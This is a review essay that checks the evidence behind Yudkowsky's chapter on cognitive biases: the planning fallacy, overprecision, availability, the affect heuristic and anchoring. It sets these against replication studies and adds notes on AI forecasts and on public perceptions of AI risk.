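The biases chapter warns of two errors in forecasting. The planning fallacy is predicting that one's own task will finish sooner than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed. Yudkowsky treats the planning fallacy as overconfidence applied to planning, but the evidence for overprecision is considerably stronger.

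### Students and their theses

The chapter's main example comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which describes five studies. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were near the end of a year-long thesis. The students predicted when they would submit it, and when they would submit it if everything went as well as possible or as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. Four students had still not finished two semesters later, so the averages cover only the other 33 and understate the delay.

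These 37 students expected to need 33.9 days on average, or 48.6 in the worst case, but took 55.5. Yudkowsky correctly reports that they finished 22 days later than expected and 7 days later than their worst-case forecast, but he omits that the 7-day gap was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 days early to 21 days late, and 18 of the students met their worst-case date.

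The 22-day gap is more solid. Only 11 of the 37 students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, when about half should have done so if the estimates were unbiased. A task can overrun by months but cannot finish before it starts, so a few very late theses could raise the average, but they would not explain why most students missed their estimates. Buehler and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern in shorter tasks.

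| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School projects | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other projects, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School projects, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

In the study of school and other projects, the researchers told some of the 104 participants that they would check the predictions. This made no difference, so the students were not just trying to impress anyone. They also believed their forecasts, giving an average chance of 74% that they would finish their school projects on time. When 78 others thought aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task and only 7% were about past experience.

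Yudkowsky also cites a 1995 study by the same three researchers. Only 13% of students finished an academic project by the date they had given themselves a 50% chance of meeting, and only 45% finished by the date they had given themselves a 99% chance of meeting. He concludes from such results that reality usually turns out "somewhat worse than the 'worst case'".

A paper he cites just before this sentence contradicts it. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked 81 students to describe how they would complete an assignment. Those who wrote a worst-case scenario predicted that, if it came true, they would finish 0.74 days after the deadline. They finished 0.11 days before it, so the worst case was significantly too pessimistic. In another experiment, with 100 students, worst-case predictions were also too pessimistic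 on average, though only slightly.

The chapter cites this paper for the claim that realistic and best-case forecasts were "indistinguishable". Realistic scenarios put completion 1.43 days before the deadline, and best-case scenarios put it 2.37 days before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was about half a standard deviation, and a comparison of groups of 27 and 21 students would miss a true difference of that size more often than not. Independent raters also judged the best-case scenarios significantly more optimistic. The experiment does support the claim that people ignore bad scenarios. Students' final predictions were about the same whichever scenario they had written, and 67% finished later than they had predicted.

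### When people underestimate and when they don't

The three researchers behind the thesis study also worked on the 2000 paper, so the chapter's evidence on planning comes from one group. Later support comes mostly from conceptual replications with other tasks, not large direct replications of the thesis study.

The wider evidence is mixed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's 2012 review of research on predicted working time, *From Origami to Software Development*, found that underestimates were more common than overestimates in engineering and management studies but not in psychology studies. In their later book, *Time Predictions* (2018), they report no general bias in either direction across all the tasks they reviewed, but software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

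The review and the thesis study disagree partly because the review covers predictions of how many hours a task requires, while the thesis study covers predictions of the date it will be done. A student may correctly estimate 40 hours of writing but overlook the other courses, illnesses and broken printers that spread those hours over two months. Surgeons make a similar error. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) compared nine surgeons' estimates with the records of 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3% but did not underestimate the time they would spend operating.

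Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give two further reasons why laboratory tasks show less bias than real projects. The tasks are short and rarely go wrong in unexpected ways. Experimenters also assign them to every participant, whereas in ordinary life people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated the work. If a customer chooses the lowest of five quotes for a job, the job will tend to overrun even if the quotes are right on average.

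The common finding that large tasks overrun more than small ones is partly a statistical artefact. Suppose several equally skilled people do the same job, and each predicts 100 hours. Some are unlucky and take 120, while others are lucky and take 80. A researcher who measures a job's size by the hours it took will record the 120-hour cases as large jobs that people underestimated and the 80-hour cases as small jobs that they overestimated. Measuring size by the predicted hours removes most of the pattern. But experiments that fix the size in advance, for example by having people count stacks of paper, still find some of it.

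### The dispute over large projects

Much of the planning fallacy's reputation comes from public works. In 2002 the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared estimated and final costs for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and across all projects final costs averaged 28% above the estimates. Flyvbjerg's team argued that honest mistakes would have included overestimates too, and that planners would have learned from them. The team concluded that promoters had deliberately quoted low figures to win approval. Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to sincere optimism as an explanation.

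Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui and Peter Love, a construction researcher in Australia, disputed this in 2018 because it compared the final cost with an early budget, made before anyone had settled the design. If a city adds two stations to a railway after approving it, the final cost includes stations that the early budget didn't cover. Overruns are usually much smaller when researchers measure them from the signing of the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the early budget is the right baseline because politicians relied on it when they decided to build.

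Flyvbjerg's baseline is better for judging whether a government knew what it was agreeing to, and Love's is better for judging how well the builders controlled costs. Neither can show that planners have the same bias as students, because deceit, changed plans and optimism can all produce the same overrun. Buehler and colleagues noted in 1994 that promoters may understate costs on purpose and that new technologies are often harder to build than anyone expects, so they studied everyday tasks instead.

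The planning fallacy holds, but in a narrower form. People often finish later than they predict, and large projects often overrun. But people do not generally underestimate how long tasks take, and outcomes are not usually worse than their worst-case estimates.

### Forecasting from similar past cases

Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, recommended an external view, in which the forecaster asks how long similar tasks took. In his essay on the subject, as reproduced on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky goes further, telling readers to ask about similar projects "without considering any of the special properties of this project" and to accept the discouraging answer as true.

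Some experimental evidence supports using past cases. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction, and this eliminated the optimistic bias. But these students also had to imagine finishing at their usual time, so, as Newby-Clark and colleagues pointed out, it is unclear whether the memories or the imagined scenario eliminated the bias.

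Other remedies have worked less well. Writing pessimistic scenarios did not change students' forecasts. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students became more realistic when they listed reasons they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

People may also underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* reviews the evidence for this. Correcting those memories is one of the few interventions that have improved predictions. If this account is right, a written record of past durations will be more useful than trying to recall them.

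Yudkowsky's advice to ignore the special properties of a project goes too far. The students' predicted and actual thesis times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A forecaster who gave everyone the average of 55 days would remove the bias but lose this information. Adding the typical delay of about three weeks to each student's forecast would be better.

Flyvbjerg's method for public works, reference class forecasting, does this with costs. The forecaster collects past projects of the same type, finds how far each exceeded its budget, and raises the new budget based on the acceptable risk of an overrun. According to guidance he helped write for the British Department for Transport in 2004, a rail budget needed an extra 40% for an even chance of being enough, and 57% for an 80% chance.

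The method is well suited to projects with many precedents, such as railways, but it is harder to apply to something nobody has built before, because the estimate depends on which past cases count as similar. Even for ordinary work, it has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen noted in 2018 that researchers had not yet evaluated the simple version, in which people make an intuitive estimate and then correct it for their usual error.

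### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence on ranges is more consistent. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained quantities such as total US egg production. Yudkowsky reports that 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside the ranges, when only about 20 should have. Other groups gave limits they were 99.9% sure of, or "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and still missed about 40% of the time. Training reduced the misses in another group from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the correct rate.

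A later study of a different task gave almost the same result. Students about to write a computer program gave 98% ranges for how long it would take them, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that 43% finished outside their range. Feedback improves estimates, but slowly. When software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks and learned the true time after each one, their ranges contained the true time for 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten.

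People seem to pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for when they estimate a range. In one experiment, separate groups gave 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% ranges for the same work, and the average widths were about the same. The 99% group would look extremely overconfident and the 50% group perhaps not at all, although their ranges were about equally wide. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen therefore think it is often more accurate to call people ignorant of confidence levels than overconfident.

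The width of people's ranges also depends on how the question is asked. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. The ranges were wider when people gave the lower and upper limits in separate answers, and wider still when they also gave a middle estimate. This fits poorly with the chapter's explanation that the expert on Substance P would give too narrow a range because of anchoring on a first guess.

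Peter Juslin and colleagues found much less overconfidence when they supplied a range and asked people how likely it was to contain the answer. They suggested in 2007 that people recall a few similar cases and assume that all cases have the same spread. As a simplified example, suppose someone remembers four comparable projects and uses the shortest and longest as limits. A new project is equally likely to fall below all four, above all four, or in any one of the three gaps between them, so it will fall outside the limits 40% of the time. The person would need to remember 19 projects for limits chosen this way to be right 90% of the time. Estimating the proportion of cases inside a given range doesn't have this flaw, because the proportion in a small sample is right on average.

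However, giving people the range does not cure overconfidence when the range is narrow. Software developers thought their projects had at least a 60% chance of coming within 10% of the predicted time, but only 15% did.

Forecasters also have a social reason to give narrow ranges. When software professionals compared four imaginary colleagues, 74% rated the one who predicted 900 to 1,100 hours as the most competent. Over half gave the lowest rating to the one who predicted 500 to 1,500 hours, although that forecast was the most likely to be right.

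### Three meanings of overconfidence

The psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three separate things. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, overplacement is wrongly thinking one is better than other people, and overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate.

Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions as a task gets harder. Someone who gets 2 out of 10 on a very hard quiz might guess that they got 3 and everyone else got 5, overestimating their own score but placing themselves too low. After an easy quiz, people tend to underestimate their score and place themselves too high. Moore and Healy argued that people have limited knowledge of their own results and even less of others', so they guess closer to what they would expect on an ordinary quiz.

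Overprecision is the most consistent of the three, and it occurs even among professional forecasters. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported in 2013 that financial executives' 80% confidence ranges for stock market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In a 2024 analysis by Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, professional economic forecasters were 53% confident on average but were right 23% of the time. The verdict on overprecision is "holds", although its size depends on the question.

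The chapter's own evidence about experts is less persuasive. Seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and none of their 50% ranges contained the true height. Seven calibrated experts making independent forecasts would all miss only 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷). But these forecasts were all about the same embankment, and engineers with the same training would probably make similar mistakes.

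### Scoring ten forecasts

The same arithmetic can test an individual. Suppose someone gives ten 90% ranges on unrelated questions, and four miss. A calibrated person has a 10% chance of missing each one, so the probability of exactly *k* misses is C(10, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten ranges miss. The probability of exactly four misses is therefore 210 × 0.0001 × 0.531, or 1.1%, and the probability of four or more is 1.3%.

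A calibrated person would therefore miss four or more about once in 78 attempts. Someone whose 90% ranges are right only 60% of the time would miss exactly four in 25% of attempts, about 22 times as often as a calibrated person. Three misses would be much weaker evidence, since a calibrated person would miss three or more in 7% of attempts.

This calculation fails if the questions are related. Ten forecasts about AI in 2030 might all depend on whether computing power keeps growing, in which case one wrong assumption could cause most of the misses.

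Research on overprecision also has to be applied with care to very small risks. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an expert's million to one is really more like 20 to 1 concerns how often the expert is wrong, not how likely the disaster is. If there is a 5% chance that the expert's reasoning is faulty, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of faulty reasoning adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, to the probability of disaster. This is still 500 times the expert's figure, which is enough to support the warning, but it is a hundredth of the 1 in 20 that a careless reader might infer.

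### The forecast Yudkowsky disowned

As an example of his own overconfidence, Yudkowsky cited his earlier estimate of a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025. Whether that happened depends on what counts as AI, which the chapter leaves open. By 2025, programs could hold a conversation, write software and pass professional exams. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they cannot yet replace the best human researchers. If he meant a machine that equals people at all intellectual work, his range ended too soon, though possibly not by much.

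We can't infer much about his calibration from either reading, because a calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges will miss one time in ten. In 2006 he could no longer see why he had thought he could give so narrow a range, and asked, "Where did I even get those numbers in the first place?" He was criticizing his method, and a forecast made without good grounds may still turn out to be nearly right.

Correcting for overprecision means moving probability from the middle of the range to both ends. Yudkowsky's range left little room for earlier dates, so widening it would mostly have meant allowing for later dates, or for AI never arriving. For someone who now expects AI to match human researchers between 2040 and 2060, widening the range also means giving more probability to dates before 2040.

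Some recent forecasts have predicted AI progress later than it happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, the median forecast was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

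The thesis studies give no reason to expect that AI will take longer than people predict. The students were predicting their own progress on work they had planned in detail and wanted to finish early. Most people who forecast AI are not building it, and some hope it will take a long time. In the last of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when someone else would finish a task, and the observers expected it to take longer than it did. The planning fallacy may apply to a different kind of forecast, a company's announcement of when its next model will be ready.

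The long record of failed AI predictions is also less informative than it looks. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and many later forecasts also named dates that passed without such machines. But until such machines exist, only predicted dates that were too early can be proved wrong, so a count of failures will always suggest that forecasters are too optimistic about AI.

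## How people judge deadly risks and new technologies

Yudkowsky attributes the neglect of extinction risk partly to people's feelings about new technologies and partly to availability, the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. His first example of this shortcut is the question of whether R is more often the first or the third letter of a word.

### Five unusual consonants

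Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. The median estimate was that each letter is twice as common in first place as in third. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it easier to think of words that start with a given letter than words that have it third.

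They had chosen the letters from a word count in which eight consonants are more common in third place and the other twelve in first place. Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden objected in 1991 that someone who knew consonants are usually more common in first place, but didn't know the exceptions, would get all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested a wider range of letters on 581 German-speaking students, using first and second place. For nearly every letter, other students could produce more words, and produce them faster, with the letter in first place. Availability therefore predicted that people would judge nearly every letter to be more common there. But the estimates followed the true order of the letters fairly well, with the differences compressed. Sedlmeier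 and colleagues described this with a formula that removes 70% of the true figure's distance from 50%. In German, R is in first place about 20% of the time, so the formula predicts an estimate of 41%. For G, the true figure is 99% and the predicted estimate is 65%.

Compression can't explain the original result, because an estimate of 41% is still on the correct side of 50%. Participants could have guessed from consonants in general, or failed to ignore the one-letter and two-letter words that the instructions excluded, and either could explain the result.

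Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the original task with 3,088 people, most of them university students. In their study, 52% judged most of the letters to be more common in first place in a word than in third, compared with 69% in 1973, and the effect size (d) fell from 0.82 to 0.09. People favoured first place for K and L and third place for N. They were evenly divided on R and V, so the largest test of Yudkowsky's statement that most people get R wrong did not support it.

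FORRT's *Availability* entry nevertheless lists the replication as successful, citing a second measure with an effect size of 0.50. People had estimated how often each letter comes first for every ten times it comes third. The published scoring rule turns answers below ten into negative scores, which should mean that people thought third place more common. Ebersole and colleagues interpreted negative scores as meaning that people thought first place more common. Either the published rule or this interpretation must be wrong, so the measure can't show whether the replication succeeded.

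A Less Wrong post, *availability heuristic considered ambiguous*, cites a 1995 experiment by Michaela Wänke and colleagues as another replication. Their subjects judged that T is more common as the first letter of a word than as the third. But T is not one of the eight exceptions, so that answer is correct for English words. The verdict on the letter study is "mixed".

### Guessing how people die

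The chapter's evidence on deadly risks comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978). They recruited 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they considered among the town's best-informed citizens. For each of 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, participants said which cause was more common and estimated how many times more common it was.

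People generally chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. According to the chapter, people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as disease. That is roughly true of the students, who estimated on average that disease killed 1.6 times as many people as accidents. The League members' average estimate was 11.6 times as many, not far below the true ratio of 15.4.

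In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, as the chapter says. This pattern can arise even if people don't tend to exaggerate any particular kind of death.

Suppose that a typical cause on the list kills 1,000 people a year, and that a person's impression of each cause's death toll is often far too high or too low. If a cause seems to kill 10 people a year, the best guess is higher than 10, because it is more likely to be a fairly common cause the person has heard little about than an even rarer one. If impressions vary around the truth as much as the true figures vary around 1,000, both measured in powers of ten, then the best guess is halfway between the impression and 1,000 on that scale. An impression of 10 (10¹) becomes a guess of 100 (10²), and an impression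 of 100,000 (10⁵) becomes a guess of 10,000 (10⁴). On average, this person will overestimate a cause that kills 10 people tenfold and underestimate one that kills 100,000 tenfold, even though no other use of the same impressions would be more accurate.

### Newspapers and acquaintances

Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as homicides, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as deaths from diabetes. Newspapers seemed a likely cause. A local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. The chapter cites a 1979 follow-up study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic as finding strong correlations between newspaper coverage and people's errors.

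Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that neither team had tested statistically whether people misjudge dramatic and quiet deaths differently. He tested this with the original data and two later datasets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He ranked the causes of death by true death toll, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and checked whether dramatic causes moved up the ranking.

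Media coverage ranked dramatic causes of death too high in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data. Pachur measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that people misjudge dramatic and quiet deaths differently and that they don't. The American data were about eight times as probable if there is a difference, and the German and Swiss data were each nearly five times as probable if there is none.

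Pachur's title calls people's minds "unbiased", which overstates his evidence. When he added eight datasets without a measure of media coverage, the overall result still leaned towards no difference but became inconclusive. An analysis using 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each cause is found a small effect in the original direction. The claim that news coverage distorts people's estimates is therefore rated "mixed", and any effect on the ranking of causes is probably small.

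Deaths among people's own acquaintances predicted their answers much better than media coverage did. After allowing for the true death tolls, the evidence favoured this link by about 120 to 1, while the evidence on media coverage was about 6 to 1 against a link. An earlier paper, *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), compared four explanations of how people judge such risks, and two did about equally well. One was that people count the cases they can recall in their social circle, and the other was that they have a roughly accurate sense of how common each risk is but overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones.

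If people judge a risk by counting the cases they remember, they are still using the availability heuristic. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the heuristic with someone who judges the risk of a heart attack by recalling acquaintances who have had one. Acquaintances are also a better guide than the news, because the causes of their deaths match the true frequencies more closely.

### Near-certain answers

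In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. The chapter quotes the results for extreme odds.

| Odds given | Correct answers if well calibrated | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
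| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

Almost a quarter of the answers had odds above 100 to 1, so a few reckless people cannot explain the whole result. Thirty per cent of the subjects gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when in fact suicide was more common.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. In the 1978 study, only 32% of students got the homicide question right, and a test with many such questions would make almost anyone seem overconfident. Sedlmeier and colleagues note that a 1997 review found less overconfidence when researchers sampled questions representatively. Subjects may also have written a million to one to mean "very sure". But they took their odds seriously enough to stake money on them, and someone who is really a million to one sure should not be wrong one time in ten, even on tricky questions.

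### Dangers outside people's experience

Yudkowsky used flood insurance to extend the availability heuristic from familiar dangers to unprecedented ones. He says people refuse to buy it even when the government heavily subsidises it. He drew on Robert Kates, a geographer who studied flood plains in 1962, for the idea that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen.

Later evidence supports a weaker claim. In 2022 the economist Katherine Wagner reported that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones had flood insurance, although premiums were only about two-thirds of the expected payouts. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that insurance purchases rise by about 9% after a flood and then gradually fall back. They also rise, by about a third as much, in unflooded places that receive the same television stations. This fits the availability heuristic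 and suggests that news can affect what people do about a danger even if it hardly changes how they rank causes of death.

People may have other reasons not to insure, such as expecting government aid after a disaster. In a 2009 experiment, Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout told people the exact probability of a loss. People bought more insurance against rare large losses than against common small ones when the expected loss and the relative price of insurance were the same. This suggests that people who know the odds do not ignore a danger just because it is rare.

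Nobody knows the odds of extinction, and the evidence on availability doesn't clearly predict whether people will guess too low or too high. People can't remember a case of it, which should lower their estimates. But people overestimated the rarest causes of death, and Tversky and Kahneman thought events that are easy to imagine seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined a particular candidate winning the 1976 US presidential election then thought that result more likely. A vivid story about a machine takeover might have the same effect.

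The public's estimates of extinction risk don't look low. Coleman and colleagues found medians of 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and the median expert 6%. There is no record of past human extinctions to check these figures against, and people unused to small probabilities may write 5% for anything they consider unlikely. Still, the comparison doesn't support the claim that people neglect extinction because they think it less likely than informed forecasters do.

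### One feeling for risk and benefit

The affect heuristic is judging something by a general good or bad feeling about it instead of by more careful thought. If people judge nuclear power this way, for example, they base their ratings of both its risks and its benefits on one overall feeling. News that it is useful should then make it seem safer, and news that it is dangerous should make it seem less useful.

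Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low, and the students then rated both. As predicted, perceived risk and benefit tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.74 (95% confidence interval −0.92 to −0.30). An interval that wide corresponds to about 12 data points, one for each combination of technology and text. Correlations between group averages like these are usually much stronger than correlations between individuals' ratings.

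Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment in two larger studies, published in 2021. They again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits for all three technologies. Three of the four texts had the predicted effect, but reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Praise for a technology's benefits again made it seem safer, which is the result that matters most to Yudkowsky's argument.

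Some of the effect may be reasonable inference. Food preservatives prevent food poisoning, so a text that praises their benefits is also evidence that they reduce a risk. The relationship also depends on how much people know. The chapter cites a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach in which financial analysts rated unfamiliar stocks as either good (high return and low risk) or bad (low return and high risk). They expected riskier stocks to have higher returns when the stocks were familiar, as standard economics predicts. The affect heuristic "holds but means something narrower", because it seems to matter most when people know little.

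In the chapter's other experiment on affect, reported by Slovic and colleagues in 2002, people gave more support to airport safety equipment that would save "98% of 150 lives" (13.6 on a scale from 0 to 20) than to equipment that would save "150 lives" (10.4), even though the first option saves three fewer people. Slovic's team suggested that people can't easily tell whether 150 is a large number but can easily see that 98% is close to the maximum.

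This experiment does not seem to have had a large direct replication, so its verdict is "not properly retested". Related results make its finding plausible. In the aircraft experiment on refugee camps, which did replicate, people preferred to help a larger share of a camp even though the number of lives saved was the same. In 2023 Andrew Vonasch and colleagues largely replicated Christopher Hsee's finding that people who see only one option may value a smaller amount more than a larger one if the smaller amount looks generous. For example, an overfilled small cup of ice cream can seem worth more than a larger serving in an underfilled cup. The preference reverses when people see both, so the 98% result probably has little bearing on officials who compare programmes side by side.

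### Public ratings of AI

Yudkowsky used himself as an example of the affect heuristic. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After studying the problem in more detail, he still expected the benefits but thought AI's risks were correspondingly hard to manage.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 25% rated its benefits as high. If people judge both from one overall feeling about AI, that feeling is now negative for most Americans and will make them exaggerate AI's dangers rather than overlook them. The survey doesn't show whether people judge this way, because they may have separate reasons for expecting large risks and small benefits.

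A single overall feeling about AI doesn't explain changes in opinion over time very well. In Ipsos's international surveys, the share of people who said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who said these products made them nervous rose from 39% to 50%.

A German study published by Philipp Brauner and colleagues in 2025 allows a more direct test. They asked 1,100 people to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in the future. Perceived risk (with a standardised weight of −0.504) and perceived benefit (0.710) together explained 96.4% of the variation in how highly people valued these possibilities. When two factors with standardised weights *b* and *c* have a correlation of *r*, the share they explain is *b*² + *c*² + 2*bcr*. Here, 0.254 + 0.504 − 0.716*r* = 0.964, so *r* is about −0.29. People did tend to see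 the riskier possibilities as less beneficial, but the correlation would be close to −1 if both ratings came from a single feeling.

People who know more about AI often expect both large benefits and large risks. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

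## Anchoring and priming

In the biases chapter, Yudkowsky warns that almost any information can influence a judgement, even when people know it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this contamination, and he suspected that it lets films shape what people believe about AI. The evidence he and later writers used comes from four effects, some of which have held up better than others.

| Effect | Example | Verdict |
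|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number people compare with the answer | People asked whether a figure is above or below 65% then give a higher estimate than people asked about 10% | Holds |
| Anchoring on a number people merely see | People expect to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17 | Mixed |
| Semantic priming | People recognise "drink" as a word faster after reading "water" | Holds |
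| Social priming | Students walk more slowly after reading words about old age | Failed |

### Numbers people are asked to compare

In their 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each subject. Subjects said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

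Anchoring also produced the largest effects in the first Many Labs project, and the effect on all four questions was larger than the original study's d of 0.93. But Klein and colleagues had changed the task by giving participants the anchor as a true limit, for example that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, before asking for an estimate. Using such a limit as a hint is sensible, so part of the effect may not be an error.

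The idea that people take the anchor as a hint can't explain every result. In an experiment the chapter cites, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States. Anchors of 1215 and 1992 shifted the answers as much as plausible years did, though nobody could have taken 1215 as a hint.

Anchors seem to have less influence on what people will pay. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had students consider a price for goods such as wine that matched the last two digits of their social security number, and reported that students with high digits then bid more. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and, according to Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A 2022 paper on shopping gives its result in its title, *Anchors on prices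 of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*.

Extinction risk is closer to the first kind of question, because people have little idea of the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. Others answered in odds after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, and their median was about 1 in 15 million. The two versions differed in format as well as in the numbers people saw, so anchoring may not be the only cause of the gap. Either way, readers need the wording of the question to interpret a survey figure for extinction risk.

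### Numbers people merely see

Nobody asks filmgoers to compare a film with reality before they give an opinion, so films would have to contaminate judgment without the explicit comparison used in the wheel of fortune experiment, which makes them a weaker prompt. The closest numerical equivalent is an anchor that people see but never compare with anything.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported such effects in 1996. In one experiment, students who had copied out pages of numbers around 4,500 later gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman retested this kind of anchoring in 2002 and called it fragile, because small changes in procedure could remove it. The restaurant example in the table comes from a 2008 paper by Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich. In 2020 David Shanks and colleagues found that a number affected price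 estimates when people first compared the price with it, but they found no such effect when the number was only part of a name.

*What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (2021) reports five experiments with consistent results. Neither a number alone nor a phrase meant to bring large or small amounts to mind shifted estimates, but the two together did. An irrelevant number apparently has little effect unless it is connected to the question, which is much less alarming than the chapter's claim about almost any information.

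### The missing explanation

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop as soon as they reach a plausible value. In his 2007 essay *Priming and Contamination*, part of the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepted this explanation for starting points that people choose themselves. For most other anchoring, he preferred Mussweiler and Strack's explanation, selective accessibility.

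*Anchoring Revisited* (2014) describes selective accessibility, one of the competing accounts of anchoring, as a two-step process. Someone asked whether the average yearly temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C first tests whether it could be 20°C by looking for facts that fit, such as hot summers. Those facts are then easier to recall when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate is too high. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), therefore called anchoring a special case of semantic priming. Yudkowsky described their supporting evidence, which was that people who had considered 20°C were quicker to recognise words like "hot" and "sun", while people who had considered 5°C were quicker with "cold" and "snow".

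Later tests have mostly gone against this account. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no evidence of the predicted activation in four experiments with an established test or in a fifth with another method. Štěpán Bahník asked people for examples after they had considered an anchor, and reported that *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*. However, Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported some evidence for the theory. Anchoring weakened, as the theory predicts, when the question itself would have brought the same facts to mind.

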